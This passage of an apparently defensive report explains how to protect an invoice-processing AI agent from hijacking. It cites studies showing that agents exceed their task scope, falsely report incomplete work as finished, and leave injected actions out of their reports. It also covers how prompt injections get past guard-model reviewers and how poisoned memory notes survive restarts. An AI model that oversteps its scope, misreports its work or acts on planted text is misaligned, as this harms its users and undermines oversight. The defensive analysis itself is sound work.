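If a hijacked agent tried to pay a £2,000 invoice five times, the limit on the weekly total would hold the third payment. A held payment should not stop the run, so the harness puts it in a queue and the agent moves on to the next email.

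The 24-hour waiting period gives staff time to cancel a payment, which is much easier than recovering money from a fraudster. The delay is minor when an invoice allows 14 days for payment, but it only helps if somebody checks the drafts before the 24 hours are up. A simple program could list repeated invoice numbers and unusual amounts for a clerk each morning.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that agents get human confirmation before taking high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that this may create only the illusion of oversight if people click through the requests.

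### How people handle approval requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

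Anthropic published these results to support making an automatic reviewer the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful in a test environment than on their own projects. Even so, a refusal rate of 5 per cent is a poor basis for security.

People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which described each action in plain language. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, though some of these may have seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

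Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This group blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who decided case by case. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the company's rule for new accounts is stronger because it requires a telephone call before the clerk can approve the payment.

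Knowing about the risks may not make people more careful either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who didn't. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?*, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample was representative.

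A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have fixed a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers received code from an agent, some of it with defects that the supplied checks did not catch. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

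Approval requests might work better if they described an action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they usually show a command and leave the user to work out what it will do. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. This suggests they look harder at a description of the work, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The clerk should see something like "Pay £3,100 to an account this supplier has never used", next to the order and the account on file. The harness should write that sentence from the accounting records, because a hijacked model could make the request sound routine.

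### How coding agents reduce the number of requests

Current coding agents ask for approval less often because a sandbox contains most of their actions and a guard model reviews many of the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask about the other three.

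Claude Code's equivalent, auto mode, is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. Persuasive excuses from the agent and instructions planted in that text therefore can't reach the reviewer directly.

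In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

The results against prompt injection are less settled. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so by the earlier formula about 4 per cent of such scenarios could still be breakable. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*,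 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August 2026 an attack that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Willison has asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

Vague requests are a separate weakness, even with no attacker involved. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on jobs such as deleting old files. The reviewers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the 143 actions that went outside the permitted scope, such as deleting another person's files. But 132 of those actions broke a rule that nobody had stated. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the approval rate for those 132 actions fell from between 67 and 92 per cent to between 8 and 26 per cent. The reviewers also blocked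 fewer legitimate actions.

Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the harness ends the run. A few hostile emails could therefore end the invoice agent's overnight run, which is another reason to set suspicious emails aside for a clerk.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each step when the work affects other teams.

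### Keeping a record the agent cannot change

If an email hijacks the agent during the night, the report it leaves for the finance manager may list the emails processed and the payments drafted without mentioning the attack. In most Arena scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply hid it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that whether an injection leaves a trace in the final response depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. An agent with hundreds of emails left to process probably would.

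An agent's summary of its work can be wrong even without an attack. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said agents often claimed to have finished work that was incomplete or broken. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5's reports on its work "say plainly what it did", but this describes the model's normal behaviour, and an attacker can instruct it to leave something out.

The harness should therefore keep the log, since all the agent's actions pass through it. To reconstruct a night's work, an investigator needs:

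- every tool call in full, with its time, its result and whether the harness allowed, held or blocked it;
- all the text the model received, with the source of each piece, including any summary that replaced earlier text;
- every change to the notes file, with the old and new wording and the email behind it;
- the instructions, permissions and report of each sub-agent;
- every approval, with the name of the person who gave it and exactly what the request displayed;
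- the versions of the model, standing instructions, payment rules and tools in use.

The harness should send each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not let the agent or the harness alter old ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends linking the entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, a changed entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recompute every hash, so the company should store a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

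A full log also holds suppliers' bank details and private emails, so it needs protection too. It is useful only if somebody compares it with what should have happened, because a hijacked agent's requests look valid. Only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

### The recovery procedure

Suppose a supplier's email on night 1 leads the invoice agent to save a false note that repeated invoices from this supplier are for separate deliveries. On night 18 the supplier sends the same £1,800 invoice twice, and the agent drafts two payments to the account on file. The next morning's check finds the duplicate. The company should then take these steps in order:

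1. **Stop the run.** Stop any sub-agents and scheduled restarts as well, and freeze payments still in their waiting period. Save copies of the context window, the notes and the sandboxes before shutting anything down.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** Cancel every token that the agent or its sub-agents could use, and block outgoing connections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts this before the investigation because it limits the damage even when nobody yet knows how the attacker got in.
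3. **Find the first hostile text.** Start with the earliest bad payment and trace each claim behind it to its source. Here the trail leads from the payment to the note, and from the note to the email on night 1. Then search for similar emails to other addresses.
4. **Inspect the stored notes and the sub-agents.** Check everything the agent has saved since night 1, and everything it has passed to or received from a sub-agent.
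5. **Undo the changes.** Clearing the conversation does not reverse anything the agent has already changed elsewhere, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out. Staff have to cancel or recover the payments, correct the records and look for other duplicates since night 1.
6. **Restart from a clean checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's notes, instructions and settings. Use one from before the first hostile text, issue new credentials, and test the agent with the hostile email before giving it access to real payments. Return its permissions gradually, and keep the email as a permanent test.

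The agent must not pay the intervening invoices again when it restarts. The accounting system's payment history is a safer guide to what the agent has already paid than the agent's own notes.

### How poisoned notes survive a restart

Restarting the agent on the morning after night 18 would clear its context window, but the harness would then load the notes file and put the false rule back in the prompt before the agent opened its first email. Restoring the backup from night 17 would also fail, because it already contains the rule. The company needs a copy from before night 1, which it won't have if it keeps backups for only a week.

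Memory poisoning can also survive routine maintenance. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening or summarising an agent's memory did not reliably remove malicious instructions. *MemoryGraft* (2025) reports that the effects of its attack last until somebody cleans or rebuilds the memory.

Deleting only the bad entries is difficult. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3 per cent of poisoned cases passed the first test of repair but only 62.5 per cent passed the second, mainly because removing the malicious memory also damaged harmless ones. For the invoice agent, losing some useful notes is better than keeping a false one. The company could rebuild the file from the log, keeping entries from its own accounting system and leaving out anything from an email until a clerk has confirmed it. The clerk will probably have more work over the next few nights.

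The company should keep checkpoints for several months, where the agent's credentials cannot delete them, with at least one copy offline. If another agent shares the notes, staff have to clean that agent's copy too, or it may send the false entry back.

### Advice to users

Someone who uses a ready-made agent usually can't change its harness or design its log. OpenAI recommends that people using its Atlas browser give narrow instructions, review confirmation requests carefully and stay logged out where possible.

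When a request is as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", a planted instruction can look like part of the job. A narrower request gives the agent and any automatic reviewer something to compare each action with. When Yang and colleagues added explicit rules and reran all 128 clean-up and maintenance tasks on each of the three coding agents, no agent proposed an action outside its scope. This is good evidence that clear limits reduce overreach, but the tasks contained no attacks, and the researchers took their rules from the answer key, whereas a user has to think of them in advance. Writing the rules takes time, and the agent stops when it meets a case the user did not foresee.

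Reviewing confirmation requests can stop a bad purchase or email, provided the user reads the request and recognises the problem. Few of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, so users shouldn't rely on review as their only protection. Review is more likely to work when an agent asks rarely and shows the recipient, the amount and the information it is about to send.

Logged-out browsing prevents a hijacked agent from using accounts the user has left open, even if the user never notices the attack. A malicious page can still mislead the agent or obtain whatever the user typed into the request. The agent also cannot read private mail, place orders through an account or do anything else that requires signing in. Logged-out browsing therefore suits a job such as comparing printer prices, but it would prevent the invoice agent from opening its mailbox. For jobs in between, OpenAI suggests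 signing in only to the sites the task needs.
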